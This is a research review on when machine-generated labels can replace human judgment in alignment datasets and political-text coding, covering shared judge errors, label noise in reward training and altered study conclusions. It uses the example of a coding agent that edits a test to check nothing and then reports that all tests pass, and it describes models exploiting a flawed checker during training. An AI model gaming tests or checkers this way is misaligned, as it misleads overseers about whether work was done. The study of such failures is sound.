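# When machine-generated labels can stand in for human judgment in alignment datasets

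## Labels in alignment datasets and the ways a machine label can fail

Alignment is the work of making AI systems behave as their developers and users intend. Much of it depends on datasets of labels, which record annotators' judgments of whether something a language model wrote was good, harmful or dishonest. Annotators used to be people, but as *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) points out, language models now do much of this work too. They grade benchmarks, supply the scores that train other models and monitor systems in use. A model in this role is a judge, and its labels are machine labels. Machine labels are cheap and fast to produce, but whether they can replace human labels depends on what the labels are for and how they go wrong.

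Alignment labels come in three main kinds. A preference label records which of two or more answers is better. Suppose a tenant asks a chatbot how to get a deposit back. One answer gives the right steps in four dry lines. The other is warm, well organised and twice as long, but gets the legal deadline wrong. The annotator picks one. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives a real example from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on chatbots. A user asks who the president of South Africa is. One model answers "Jacob Zuma", while the preferred answer names Cyril Ramaphosa and adds that the information may be out of date.

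A harm label records whether a text is unsafe, or how unsafe it is. Suppose a user asks which household cleaners are dangerous to mix, and the reply names two and the gas they give off when mixed. A worried parent needs that information, but a few readers could misuse it. The annotator has to decide where the reply falls between "safe" and "seriously harmful".

An oversight label records whether a model behaved in an unwanted way, such as cheating on a task or deceiving its user. For example, a coding agent (a model that writes and runs software on its own) might be asked to fix a program that fails a test. The labeler sees in the log that the agent edited the test so that it no longer checks anything, then ended with the message "all tests now pass", which is true. The labeler has to decide whether the agent cheated.

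Sensible people could differ on all of these, so projects write a codebook that defines each label and explains how to apply it. For the coding agent, the codebook might count any change to a test as cheating unless the user asked for it, and require annotators to read the whole log. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (Fang, Garcia Bernardo and van Kesteren, 2026) reproduces a codebook for scoring how specific a student's study goal is. "Prepare for the tutorial" scores 0, while a goal that names the tutorial and commits the student to reading all five assigned articles scores 2. When a model does the labelling, the codebook becomes the core of its prompt, so a vague codebook damages both human and machine labels.

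Annotators differ even with a good codebook. If six people out of ten call the reply about cleaners harmful and four call it safe, the majority label is "harmful". To check a judge, a project asks several people to label a sample of items, the reference set, and compares the judge's labels with theirs. Establishing the true label takes expert consensus or heavy quality control, which most projects lack the resources for. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) describes a group's answers as the common approximation of the true label. This approximation can be rough. In the experiments of *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), leaving out the most inconsistent annotators changed the majority harm label on 18.6% of prompts.

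### Reliability, validity and kinds of error

Reliability is the degree to which independent annotators, or repeated rounds of labelling, give the same labels. Validity is the degree to which the labels capture what they are meant to measure. Content analysts, who turn texts into data by hand, test reliability first, usually with a chance-corrected measure of agreement such as Krippendorff's alpha. Artstein and Poesio explain in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics* that if annotators are inconsistent, either some of them are wrong or the labelling scheme does not suit the data. Agreement does not establish validity, though, because two observers can share a prejudice and both be wrong.

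Suppose three annotators check the records of twenty coding agents, six of which cheated. Two of the six admit it in their closing messages. The other four disabled a test and left this out of their tidy summaries. The annotators are in a hurry, so they read only the closing messages. They all flag the two agents that confessed and pass the other eighteen. Because they agree on every record, reliability is perfect, but their labels miss four of the six cheats.

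Random error has no pattern. It can come from a lapse of attention or from a judge that answers differently when run twice, and collecting more labels per item averages it out. Systematic error leans in one direction or depends on the content. A judge that favors long answers will repeatedly choose the wrong advice about the deposit, and running it ten more times will only make the mistake look more certain. Fang and colleagues connect this distinction to measurement: random error mostly reduces reliability, while systematic error threatens validity.

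Shared error is a mistake that several annotators make together, so that their agreement hides it. The hurried annotators made one. It matters a good deal when developers check one model with another. Gorbett and colleagues consider two judges that wrongly accept false claims at rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, with a correlation of $\rho$ between their errors. Both accept the same false claim at the rate

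$$p_1 p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}.$$

If two judges mislabel 10% and 5% of false claims and their errors are independent, both are wrong on 0.5% of those claims. If the better judge errs only where the worse one does, both are wrong on 5%, ten times as many, even though each judge's error rate is the same. The second pair also agrees more often, on 95% of the false claims instead of 86%, so choosing the pair with higher agreement would mean choosing the worse one.

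Language models used as judges share many of their errors. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), nine models from seven developers judged whether one sentence follows from another on 1,000 items, each already labelled by 100 people. All nine models were wrong together on 51 items, when less than one would be expected if their errors were independent. Kohli calculates that the panel carried about as much information as 2.2 independent votes. When all nine agreed, they matched the human majority 91% of the time, whereas independent voters would have been right almost always. Some of the 51 may be open questions rather than mistakes, since a third of the 1,000 items came from those that people disagreed on most. The models, which include GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, are also no longer the newest, but newer models may not err more independently, since *Correlated Errors in Large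 Language Models* (2025) found that the more accurate models were, the more their errors coincided.

People share errors too. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that annotators who work under the same conditions can be biased in the same direction on the same prompts. A human reference set therefore needs to be checked for shared errors.

### Three uses of labels

One use is to estimate a rate or to compare systems. Suppose 20 of 1,000 agent runs involve cheating, and a judge gets any given run wrong 5% of the time, whatever the run looks like. It flags 19 of the 20 cheats and also 49 of the 980 honest runs. The judge is right 95% of the time, and it puts the cheating rate at 6.8% instead of 2%. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a review of 58 studies of faulty automatic checkers, give the general relation. In terms of rates, with $a$ for the share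 of honest runs that the judge flags and $m$ for the share of cheats that it misses,

$$\text{measured rate} = a + (1 - a - m)\times\text{true rate}.$$

So random flips, which favour neither label on any single item, still raise the estimated rate of a rare behaviour. They do less harm to comparisons between agents. If a second agent cheats on 6% of its runs, the same judge estimates 10.4% but still ranks the two agents correctly. But if the second agent writes more convincing closing messages, so that the judge misses half of its cheating and flags only 1% of its honest runs, its measured rate falls to 3.9% and it wrongly appears more honest than the first.

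Social scientists know this problem from regression, where labelling errors that correlate with the variables under study bias the estimates, however small the average error is. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) makes this result central to its case for checking machine labels. A systematic error that is the same for every item does not bias a slope, though it does bias an average. In a simulation by Fang and colleagues, where the true slope was 0.50, adding one point to every score left the estimated slope at 0.49, while random noise cut it to 0.29.

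When labels are used for training, random error often does surprisingly little damage. Reidsma and Carletta, in *Reliability Measurement without Limits*, showed that machine learning tolerates unreliable labels as long as the disagreement looks like noise, but learns any pattern in the disagreement as if it were real. Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, flipped 30% of the labels in four preference datasets at random. Reward models, which learn from such labels to score answers, still reached between 79% and 95% of their best accuracy. But *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (2024) found that the quality of trained models' summaries and dialogue can be highly sensitive to the noise rate. Tolerance also varies by model. Among the studies that Gupta and Joshi review, Qwen2.5-7B reached 72% on a mathematics benchmark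 with the rewards for 40% of questions flipped, against 76% without noise, while Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30%.

Systematic error in training can be far worse, because the model can learn to produce whatever triggers the error. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained models on arithmetic with a checker that was correct except that it passed any answer containing a chosen word. When the word was "Certainly", the model learned to open with it and still reasoned mostly correctly, but stopped improving too early. When the word was "python", the model learned to write what looked like code, ending in an arbitrary number. Gupta and Joshi report that its accuracy finished at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with a clean checker. Accuracy could collapse even when the checker wrongly passed very few answers at the start of training, so the checker's initial error rate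 was a poor predictor of collapse.

Labels can also define what counts as the right answer, as when they form the answer key of a benchmark or fix where "harmful" begins. This use tolerates the least error. Adding annotators still averages out random mistakes, but a systematic error becomes part of the standard and affects every accuracy figure later measured against it. Who may set the standard is a separate question. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes annotators who extend the designers' own judgment, annotators who supply evidence about some fact, and annotators who have authority because they represent a wider population. A machine label could fill either of the first two roles, since the designers can check whether it matches what they meant, and the value of evidence depends on its accuracy. The third role is harder to fill, because a model might predict the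 public's answer perfectly and still have no authority to give it on the public's behalf.

### Three meanings of "stand in"

Researchers who conclude that a model can stand in for human annotators may be making any of three claims, which are easy to confuse although none implies another. The first is that the model agrees with a group of people as well as another person would. Calderon and colleagues test this by leaving out one annotator at a time and checking whether the model or the omitted annotator comes closer to the rest. The second is that analyzing the machine labels leads to the same conclusions as analyzing human labels. The third is that a system trained on the machine labels behaves like one trained on human labels.

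A judge can agree with human labels on nearly every record and still rank two agents in the wrong order if its few errors favour one of them. A judge can also get the overall cheating rate exactly right while mislabelling twenty runs, if ten are false alarms and ten are misses.

High agreement with human labels does not guarantee a good training outcome either. People measure agreement on answers that exist before training starts, but training produces new ones. Gupta and Joshi cite a checker whose rate of rejecting wrong answers fell from 68% to 17% as the model that wrote the answers grew stronger. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) shows theoretically that training can be very slow even with a reward model that ranks every pair of answers correctly, because accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, while the speed of learning depends on how far apart they are. Conversely,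 Shen and colleagues trained serviceable reward models on labels with 30% random flips, which would do badly on most tests of agreement.

The same labeling errors can affect conclusions and training differently. The label flips that did not ruin those reward models would turn a true cheating rate of 2% into a measured 31%. Conversely, an analyst who used the "python" checker to estimate a model's accuracy before training could have come very close to the truth if few answers yet contained the word, but training with that checker wrecked the model.

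### What social science can and cannot lend

Researchers in politics and communication have long had to defend labels for contested concepts. *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data* (Hayes and Krippendorff, 2007) gives a typical example in which five people read newspaper articles about an election and rate whether the tone makes the challenger look like a sure loser or a likely winner. No instrument can measure this, or whether the reply about cleaners is harmful. Researchers in the field therefore support their labels by giving annotators common written instructions, having them work separately, and using a random sample of the material. The field's better journals typically require numerical evidence of reliability. Alignment researchers can adopt most of these practices unchanged.

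Statistical corrections can also combine a small set of human labels with a large set of machine labels. *Large Language Models, Machine-Assisted Cultural Analytics, and the Agentic Turn* (2026) notes that these corrections work relative to the human labels used as a reference, so researchers still have to show that those labels are valid.

The analogy with social science weakens when labels are used to train a model, because the model changes its answers in response to them and drifts towards whatever the annotator wrongly rewards. Social scientists mostly analyse their labels, and miscoding a newspaper article does not change the article. Some of the statistical methods for correcting label errors still carry over. In *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026), which treats machine preference labels as biased substitutes for human ones, correcting for the machine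 judge's bias produced better-aligned models than simply mixing the two sets of labels.

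## How closely language models match human coders of political and media text

Political scientists and communication researchers have compared language models with human annotators since early 2023. Their results vary widely, with one model outperforming experts with doctorates and another missing nine in ten of the texts it should have found. Much of this variation comes from what the researchers asked the models to do and which people they compared them with.

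### Early comparisons

*ChatGPT outperforms crowd workers for text-annotation tasks* (Gilardi, Alizadeh and Kubli, 2023) compared GPT-3.5 with online crowd workers on 6,183 tweets and news articles, mostly about content moderation on social media. GPT-3.5, the crowd workers and trained political science students used the same codebook to label the texts for relevance, topic, stance and framing. Measured against the students' labels, GPT-3.5 was on average about 25 percentage points more accurate than the crowd workers, at a thirtieth of the cost.

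The model also looked more consistent than people. Two runs of GPT-3.5 at its default setting gave the same label 91% of the time, compared with 79% for two students and 56% for two crowd workers. But two runs of one model are closer to one reader labeling a text twice than to two separate readers, and they will often repeat the same mistake. The accuracy figures are generous too, because Gilardi and colleagues counted only texts on which the students agreed, which left out many of the hardest. Even then, GPT-3.5 correctly judged whether a text was relevant only 59% to 83% of the time, depending on the dataset, so it could beat crowd workers without being very accurate.

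*Large Language Models Outperform Expert Coders and Supervised Classifiers* (Törnberg, 2024) tested annotators on a question with a known answer, so it did not need human labels as the standard. The task was to identify which of two parties a politician belonged to from a single tweet. On 500 tweets from US politicians, GPT-4 was right 93.4% of the time. Three researchers with doctorates in political science or related fields averaged 83%, and their majority vote reached 86%. Ten crowd workers voting together reached 85.4%. For one tweet praising Down Syndrome Awareness Month, two of the three experts and eight of the ten crowd workers guessed that the politician was a Democrat. GPT-4 correctly answered Republican and cited the party's opposition to abortion in its explanation. However, the task suits a model that has processed a great deal of text about American politics. It also does not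 require annotators to apply somebody else's definition, which is most of what labelling involves.

Heseltine and Clemm von Hohenberg (2024), in *Large language models as a substitute for human experts*, compared GPT-4 with expert annotators on whether a text was political, how negative it was, its sentiment and its ideology. The texts were tweets and news articles from the United States, Chile, Germany and Italy. GPT-4 classified up to 95% of texts correctly, but it was less accurate on longer news articles and slightly less accurate in languages other than English. Accuracy rose when a human expert labeled the texts on which several GPT-4 runs disagreed.

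### Tests on harder ground

Language models learn from internet text, which can include the datasets that researchers later use to test them. A model that has seen the answers may do well from memory and then fail on new material, a problem called contamination. Pangakis and Wolken (2024) guarded against it in *Keeping Humans in the Loop* by using 11 datasets that were password-protected or came directly from the researchers who made them. GPT-4 may have seen some of the tweets and speeches in training, but probably not the labels. The datasets yielded 27 yes-or-no tasks, such as identifying hate speech and deciding whether a Syrian death record described a targeted killing.

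Across 27 tasks, GPT-4's median agreement with the original human labels was 85%. Accuracy can mislead when a category is rare. If only one text in twenty belongs to the category, a model that never finds any is right 95% of the time. Recall and precision are less prone to this problem. Recall is the share of the texts people put in a category that the model also finds, and precision is the share of the texts the model flags that people also put in the category. On nine tasks, at least one of the two fell below 0.5, so GPT-4 missed more than half of the texts it should have found, or more than half of the texts it flagged were false alarms, or both. The lowest precision was 0.03, or about 97 false alarms in every 100 texts flagged.

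F1 combines precision and recall into one score between 0 and 1. *Automated Annotation with Generative AI Requires Validation* (Pangakis, Wolken and Fasching, 2023), an earlier version of the study, reports an F1 below 0.56 on a quarter of the tasks and above 0.83 on another quarter. Two tasks that used the same collection of political speeches had scores of 0.26 and 0.81, so a high score on one task does not guarantee a high score on another, even when both use the same texts.

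Kristensen-McLachlan, Canavan and colleagues (2025), in *Are chatbots reliable text annotators?*, found a similar contrast. Three research assistants labelled tweets from US news organisations for political content and for the presence of an exemplar, a person whose case illustrates a wider issue. They agreed closely on both, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.86 for political content and 0.84 for exemplars. GPT-4 did well on political content, but its recall on exemplars fell to 0.1 with a generic prompt and no examples. A model can therefore do badly on a task even when people agree closely on it.

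Bojić and colleagues (2025) had 33 people and eight model variants rate texts for sentiment, political leaning, emotional intensity and sarcasm. According to *Bridging Human and Model Perspectives* (2025), GPT-4 was more consistent than the people on political stance and sentiment. Haman (2026) notes in *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Coders?* that neither people nor models labelled sarcasm reliably.

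Haman's own test suggests that models have improved greatly since GPT-3.5. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote 1,000 posts about academic research, and 59 models sorted them into five categories, including praise, critique and sarcasm. The best low-cost models matched the reference labels on 97% to 99% of posts, though one small model, Llama 3.2 3B, matched only 4% on the hardest sarcasm. But the reference labels came from the two models that wrote the posts and a third, Claude Opus 4.1, and Haman kept only posts on which all three agreed, which excluded most ambiguous posts. The three models may also have made some of the same mistakes, although Haman checked the final labels by hand.

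*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (Nakamura, Tan and Yean, 2026) is a newer and broader comparison that uses real political texts. The three researchers took one labelling task from each of 14 political science studies and drew 100 texts for each task. They labelled all the texts themselves and gave the same texts to 13 models, the newest of which was GPT-5.5. On the seven tasks where the researchers agreed most, their average alpha was 0.61, and every model except the oldest scored between 0.47 and 0.64 against them. On the other seven tasks, the researchers' alpha was 0.28, and the same models scored between 0.29 and 0.44.

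Models and people also had difficulty with the same texts. On the tasks with higher human agreement, the models matched one researcher on 89% of texts where the other two agreed, and on 66% where the other two disagreed. Crowd workers, who labelled a subset of the texts, agreed with the researchers much less than the models did.

### Party cues as a systematic error

A model can agree with people about as well as they agree with each other and still be biased in one direction. In an experiment by Ennser-Jedenastik and Meyer (2018), ten people read 200 statements about immigration from Austrian election manifestos and judged each one positive, negative or neutral. The researchers had removed the original party names, then either added a party name at random or left the statement anonymous. The same bland promise of a modern immigration policy might be attributed to the Greens, the far-right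 Freedom Party, one of two parties nearer the centre, or no party. Vallejo Vera and Driggers (2025), in *LLMs as annotators*, gave the statements to four models, two from OpenAI and two from Meta.

When a statement came with the party name "Greens", the models were 13.9 percentage points more likely to call it positive than when it came with no party name. "Freedom Party" made them 17.2 points more likely to call it negative. People leaned the same way for these two parties, but less strongly. Centrist party names also affected the models' judgments, but not people's. Telling the models to ignore the party did not remove the effect.

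When Vallejo Vera and Driggers added the name of the centre-left Social Democrats, GPT-4o changed 18% of its neutral labels to positive and none to negative. People changed similar shares of their neutral labels in each direction, so averaging would largely cancel out their changes but not GPT-4o's. Repeating the labelling would not have exposed this one-sided shift, because each model mostly gave the same answers across ten runs.

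Taking account of the party is sometimes reasonable, because a vague promise to deal with immigration means something different coming from the Greens than from the Freedom Party. But a researcher measuring how far the two parties' manifestos differ would partly be measuring the associations that the model learned in training. The bias also depends on the subject. The models showed no consistent lean for or against particular parties on 200 statements about mostly less divisive issues, so a check on those statements would have missed the bias.

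### Why the studies disagree

Content analysts distinguish manifest content, which is visible on the surface of a text, such as a mention of taxes, from latent content, which a reader has to infer, such as sarcasm. The distinction matters when choosing human coders. *Measuring complex constructs in large-scale text* (2026) suggests that non-experts may be able to label the cause of a disease when a medical text states it plainly, but that latent content may need experts.

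It explains some of the results for models too. Pangakis and Wolken found that GPT-4 did well on tasks close to summarising, such as judging whether a manifesto sentence concerned the past, present or future. It did worse at telling national, racial and religious identities apart, or inferring the conversation around a tweet. But guessing a politician's party from a Bible verse is about as latent as a task can be, and GPT-4 beat the experts at such guesses. It may matter more whether a concept is common in a model's training text, as party loyalties are, or whether researchers defined it for their own purposes, like the exemplar. Halterman and Keith (2026), cited by Nakamura and colleagues, found that models can struggle with codebooks for concepts that researchers have defined this way.

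Nakamura and colleagues coded the texts themselves without training, a practice round or discussion of hard cases, so that they would have only the information the models had. Their codebooks came from short descriptions in published articles, which GPT-5.5 helped turn into instructions. The researchers' agreement with each other reached an alpha of 0.8 on only one of the 14 tasks, and they accept that a trained team would probably agree more. Their main result therefore shows that models keep up with careful but untrained readers who work from limited instructions. Several recent models also kept up when the researchers rewrote one codebook with clearer rules for mixed cases. The researchers' own alpha rose from about 0.27 to 0.64, and these models reached between 0.54 and 0.64 against them. Two of the weaker models did worse with the longer codebook.

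Some of the strongest results come from comparing averages. Benoit, De Marchi and colleagues (2025), in *Using Large Language Models to Analyze Political Texts through Natural Language Understanding*, had three models summarise what 235 party manifestos said on six issues. Each model then scored every summary from 1 to 7, with and without worked examples, which gave up to 18 scores per party and issue. On economic policy, social policy, immigration and the European Union, the mean of these scores correlated at 0.87 to 0.92 with the mean rating from surveys of country experts. This is close to the highest correlation that could be expected, because the means of two random halves of an expert survey correlated at 0.88 to 0.95 on the same issues.

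Averaging explains much of the agreement between models and experts. In one of the surveys, experts' ratings of the same party had a typical standard deviation of 3.3 points on a 20-point scale, but the standard error of their mean was only 0.75. Individual errors cancel out, so the average of a panel of models can track the average of a panel of experts even if any single score is unreliable. That is enough for a study of party positions, but it is weaker support for using models to label a dataset that needs each label to be right.

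The correlation between the models' and experts' scores on decentralisation was only 0.49, compared with 0.78 between halves of the expert survey. Benoit and colleagues point out that almost every manifesto favours decentralisation, while experts draw on everything they know about a party and spread the parties across the whole scale. The models were probably reading the manifestos correctly, and the experts were answering a broader question.

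The effect of contamination is harder to estimate. Pangakis and Wolken suggest it as one reason why GPT-4 did worse in their tests than in earlier ones, but their tasks also differed in other ways. Benoit and colleagues removed party names from the summaries and had GPT-4o score them again. The new scores had a correlation of 0.99 with the originals, so the names in the summaries probably did not drive the scoring. Party names could still have influenced how the summaries were written, because the models that wrote them had the full manifestos, names included.

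### When the human labels are the weaker side

A score that treats human labels as the truth counts every disagreement against the model, whoever made the mistake. Suppose that in Törnberg's task nobody knew the politicians' parties, and the experts' majority vote served as the truth. If a model is right at rate $m$, the experts at rate $h$, and their errors are independent, they agree at the rate

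$$mh + (1-m)(1-h).$$

If GPT-4's accuracy is $m = 0.934$ and the experts' is $h = 0.86$, GPT-4 would score about 81% when graded against the experts' labels. The score would be higher if GPT-4 and the experts tended to mislabel the same tweets, but at most about 93%. A model that copied the experts' labels, mistakes included, would score 100% and rank above GPT-4, despite being right on only 86% of tweets.

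Human labels in political science are sometimes unreliable. Mikhaylov, Laver and Benoit (2012) asked trained annotators to apply the scheme behind a widely used manifesto dataset, and according to Benoit and colleagues, the annotators' reliability was typically between 0.3 and 0.5. A model's low score against labels like these is weak evidence that the model labels text badly.

The same problem affects comparisons with older classifiers that learn from human labels. In Kristensen-McLachlan and colleagues' study, a small classifier of this kind did best on exemplars and matched GPT-4 on political content. Pangakis and Wolken found that such a classifier beat GPT-4 on 10 of 14 tasks after training on 1,000 examples. But as Törnberg points out, these classifiers learn their annotators' errors along with their good judgments, and are then scored as correct for reproducing those errors. For example,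 *High risk of political bias in black box emotion inference models* (2025) traces one model's bias towards particular politicians to the people who labelled its training data, even though they were told to judge the text and not their own feelings about it. Testing the model against those people's labels could count the bias as accuracy.

Researchers can also estimate accuracy without treating any annotator's labels as the truth. *A Bayesian latent class analysis approach for assessing the accuracy* (2026) estimates the accuracy of people and models from the pattern of their answers on 801 Canadian tweets about public health measures. The language model caught an estimated 63% of the tweets that opposed the measures, more than most of the five human annotators, whose rates ranged from 54% to 61%. But it correctly labeled only 84% of the other tweets as not opposing the measures, compared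 with 94% to 100% for the human annotators. Estimates like these depend on assumptions about how much the annotators' errors overlap, which their answers alone may not reveal.

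## Whether published findings survive when a model does the coding

Political scientists usually collect labels to test claims, such as the claim that opposition politicians are more hostile online than members of the government. A model can label almost every text correctly and still reverse the result of such a test, as the judge did with the two coding agents.

Suppose a researcher compares 1,000 opposition posts, of which 120 are hostile, with 1,000 government posts, of which 90 are hostile. Much of the opposition's hostility is sarcastic, and the model reads sarcasm literally, so it misses 50 of the hostile posts. It also wrongly flags 10 harmless ones. The government is blunter, and the model misses only 5 of its hostile posts but mistakes 25 stern announcements for attacks. The model therefore counts 80 hostile posts from the opposition and 110 from the government, which reverses the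 finding even though 95.5% of its labels are correct. Both the true difference and the false one pass the usual test of statistical significance, so the researcher could not detect the error from the results.

Each group's count is off by its false alarms minus its misses. With $f$ for false alarms and $u$ for misses, each as a share of all the posts in a group,

$$\text{measured difference} = \text{true difference} + (f_1 - u_1) - (f_2 - u_2).$$

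Here the true difference is 3 percentage points. Errors on the opposition's posts lower it by 4 points and errors on the government's posts lower it by another 2, so the measured difference is −3. When the groups are the same size, errors can move the difference by up to twice the overall error rate. An accuracy of 95.5% therefore guarantees the direction of a finding only if the true difference is larger than 9 points.

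If the model had spread the same 90 mistakes evenly, missing 26% of hostile posts and wrongly flagging 2% of non-hostile posts in both groups, it would have counted about 106 and 84 hostile posts. The opposition would still look more hostile, but the difference would no longer be significant, and the researcher would probably report no difference.

### How often machine labels change a conclusion

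Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, measured how often this happens. They took 37 labelling tasks from 21 social science datasets of party manifestos, tweets, news articles, survey answers and other texts. Eighteen models each labelled the texts with at least five prompts per task, producing 13 million labels in total. The models ranged from small ones with a billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) to GPT-4o.

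The researchers then drew up 2,361 hypotheses, each comparing how often a label appeared in two groups of texts. About half used information that came with the data, such as whether a manifesto was Conservative or Labour. The rest split the texts by keyword, for example into tweets that did and did not contain "Trump". For each hypothesis they ran the same regression with the human labels and with each set of machine labels:

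$$\log\frac{P(y=1)}{P(y=0)} = b_0 + b_1 x,$$

where $y$ is the label and $x$ marks the group. The conclusion was whether $b_1$ differed significantly from zero at the 5% level and, if so, in which direction. A conclusion from machine labels was wrong if it invented a difference that the human labels did not show, missed one that they did show, or reversed it.

GPT-4o's labels led to a wrong conclusion for 26% of the hypotheses where the human labels showed no difference and 36% of those where they showed one. The overall error rate, which weights the two groups equally, was 31%. Labels from the smallest models led to a wrong conclusion about half the time.

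| Source of labels | Overall error rate | Invented differences | Missed differences | Reversed differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | 50% | 26% | 59% | 16% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 37% | 29% | 37% | 7% |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion | 32% | 26% | 32% | 5% |
| GPT-4o | 31% | 26% | 32% | 4% |
| Random labels | 53% | 8% | 93% | 4% |

Missed differences were the most common error for every model, though only narrowly for the strongest. Random labels rarely produced false differences, because they removed nearly all differences, real or not, so a low rate of false differences doesn't prove that labels are good. The models produced far more false differences than the random labels did, which suggests that they often made more mistakes on one group than another, as in the example of the sarcastic opposition.

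The models were worse at estimating the size of a difference than its direction. When GPT-4o's labels gave a significant result in the right direction, the estimated difference was still off by about 40% on average. Only 2.7% of these estimates came within 10% of the figure from the human labels.

Error rates also varied greatly by task. GPT-4o's error rate was 2% for detecting humour and 49% for judging the political leaning of news articles. It was 47% for judging relevance in one of the tweet collections from Gilardi and colleagues' study, which had helped make the case for machine annotation.

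A model's F1 score only loosely predicted how often its labels led to wrong conclusions. Labels that scored below 0.5 typically did so more than 40% of the time, so a low score is a good reason to reject a model. A high score was not enough to justify accepting one, since on one task that used essays, some machine labels scored 0.93 and still gave the wrong conclusion for half of the hypotheses. On several tasks, the models' mistakes were more harmful than random mistakes would have been at the same F1 score.

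Baumann and colleagues found that a model can also pass Calderon and colleagues' test of whether it labels as well as a human annotator and still distort a regression. On most of the five tasks they used for this comparison, though, models that agreed better with individual annotators led to fewer wrong conclusions.

### Choosing a model to get a result

Baumann and colleagues call these errors "LLM hacking", after p-hacking, the practice of varying an analysis until it gives a significant result. Most would be accidents, but a researcher who wanted a particular answer could nearly always get it. At least one combination of model and prompt produced a significant difference for 94% of the hypotheses where the human labels showed none. Where the human labels did show a difference, some combination hid it for 98% of hypotheses and reversed it for 68%.

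These figures partly reflect the number of attempts, since 18 models and at least five prompts give a researcher about 90 combinations to try. But even when the search was limited to the seven strongest models, some combination produced a false difference for 70% of hypotheses, and some combination missed a real one for 68%. Readers of the finished paper would see only one respectable model and one sensible prompt. Baumann and colleagues therefore recommend that researchers commit to their models and prompts in advance and report the results from all of them.

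This finding holds even if the human labels are wrong. If two models' labels for the same texts lead to significant results in opposite directions, at least one of those results is wrong.

### What the error rate leaves open

The 31% does not mean that machine labels would overturn a third of published findings. Researchers usually test differences they have some reason to expect, while many of the 2,361 hypotheses came from splitting texts by keyword. Errors were also less common when differences were larger, so a field that studies large differences should see fewer of them.

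Many of the wrong conclusions involved results near the significance threshold. A result exactly on the threshold will end up on the wrong side about half the time after any unbiased change in the labels, however small. Among hypotheses that narrowly missed significance with human labels, close to 70% became significant with machine labels. Baumann and colleagues tested whether the human and machine estimates differed significantly, and found that they did in only 58% to 66% of the cases with a wrong conclusion, depending on the model. Excluding the cases where they did not would lower the strongest models' error rate to roughly 20%, which is still high. Some of the remaining errors also involved results far from the threshold, which a researcher would consider safe.

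The human labels may contain mistakes too. Baumann and colleagues dropped texts on which annotators disagreed and treated the remaining labels as correct. But in 14 of the 37 tasks each text had only one label, so disagreement could not reveal mistakes. In a few of these tasks the label was a matter of record, such as a politician's party, but in others it was one annotator's judgment, and any mistake in it counted against the model. Baumann and colleagues accept that the true error rate could be higher or lower than their estimate. When they allowed for chance variation in which texts the datasets included, the overall rate barely changed, but that check would not detect mistaken labels.

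Dropping the disputed texts also weakens the study's evidence that agreement between human annotators did not predict how often machine labels led to wrong conclusions. After filtering, the average alpha was 0.91, and among the tasks with more than one annotator, only five had an alpha below 1. With so little variation in agreement, the study could hardly have detected a relationship. It still shows that machine labels can lead to wrong conclusions even on texts that people agree about, so high human agreement is not enough to justify using machine labels.

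### Whether a few human labels solve the problem

Baumann and colleagues compared 21 ways a researcher could use a budget for a few hundred human labels. To select texts for people to label, they sampled at random, used the model's self-reported uncertainty, or predicted where the model would make mistakes. They then used the human labels alone, mixed them with machine labels, or used them to correct the estimate statistically. For the machine labels, they used a randomly chosen model, GPT-4o, or the model that did best on the human-labelled texts.

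Mixing human labels with machine labels did little good because it replaced only a few machine labels and left the errors in the rest. The analysis still found differences for 30% to 38% of the hypotheses where none existed. With as few as 100 human labels, one of the statistical corrections reduced this to about 5%, the rate that the significance test allows. However, corrected estimates are less precise, and the corrections missed a larger share of real differences than mixing did, by up to 60 percentage points.

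On average, the best method was to discard the machine labels and use only the human ones. With 1,000 human labels, the overall error rate fell to about 20%. With 100, the analysis found false differences only about 10% of the time, partly because such a small sample reveals few differences of any kind. When human labels were very scarce, adding labels from a strong model could still reduce the overall error rate. The method of choosing texts had little effect, and picking the best model for each task instead of always using GPT-4o lowered the error rate by only about 4 points.

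The comparison treats human labels as more accurate than they would be in a real project. The researchers drew the human labels from the same set they used as the truth, so every human label counted as correct. A project that hires new annotators will get some wrong labels, and if those errors are systematic, they will bias both the human-only estimate and the corrected one.

### Re-running published studies

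Yang, Wang, Zhou and Xu (2025) took 14 recent papers from leading political science journals and had 15 models relabel texts that people or older classifiers had originally coded. They repeated the papers' analyses with the new labels and report that the estimates varied widely from model to model and that the papers' conclusions often changed. The models agreed poorly with the original labels and only moderately with each other. Adding a few worked examples to the prompt helped only slightly. Statistical correction reduced the bias, but it took 600 to 1,000 or more human labels before this benefit outweighed the loss of precision.

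More exact figures are available only second-hand, so they deserve less weight than Yang's own description of the results. *Yang, Wang, Zhou & Xu (2025) — LLM Annotation Evaluation*, a set of reading notes on the study, gives alphas of 0.12 to 0.41 between the models and the original labels, and changed conclusions in 37% of cases. According to a companion note, *LLM Choice Changes Research Conclusions 37% of the Time*, a conclusion counted as changed if the estimate differed in sign or in whether it was statistically significant.

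Even if the alphas are right, they do not show that the models labelled badly. Some of the original labels came from classifiers that make errors too, and Nakamura and colleagues found that careful people also disagree about texts like these. Rare categories can also lower alpha sharply. On four of their 14 tasks, fewer than 14% of the labels were positive, and alpha among the researchers was below 0.45 even though any two of them gave the same label more than 85% of the time.

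The changed conclusions are harder to dismiss because they show that some findings depend on who or what does the labelling, though they don't show whether the original paper or the model was right. We could better judge how serious this is if we knew how often a second team of people would change the same conclusions, but neither Baumann and colleagues nor Yang reports that figure.

### A replication with a second human team

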